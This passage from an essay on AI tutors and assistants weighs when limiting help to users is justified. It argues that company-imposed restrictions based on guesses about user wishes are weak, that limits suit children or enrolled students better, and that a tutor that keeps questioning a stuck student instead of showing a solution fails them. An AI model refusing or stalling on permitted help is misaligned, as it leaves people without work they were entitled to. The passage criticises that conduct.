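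The reply is convincing when the person has made such a choice. It is much weaker when a company only guesses what she would endorse, because a company could defend almost any restriction that way, and could equally claim that users would endorse depending on its product. Liu and colleagues' participants never asked anyone to protect their persistence, and some may have had no interest in getting better at fractions.

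Limits on an assistant's help are easier to justify for children, because schools already decide what they practise and when they may use a calculator. A university teacher who sets up a tutor for her course also has a stronger case for limits than a company does, because her students enrolled to learn the subject and can ask her why the limits exist. But a student who is still stuck after several serious attempts needs to see a solution, and a tutor that keeps asking questions instead is not helping the student learn.

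For adults outside a course, telling them how much they rely on an assistant is easier to justify than refusing to answer. The assistant would still give a nurse the dose she asks about immediately. It could also tell a student that this is the fifth integral it has solved for her this week and offer her one to try, which she could decline.
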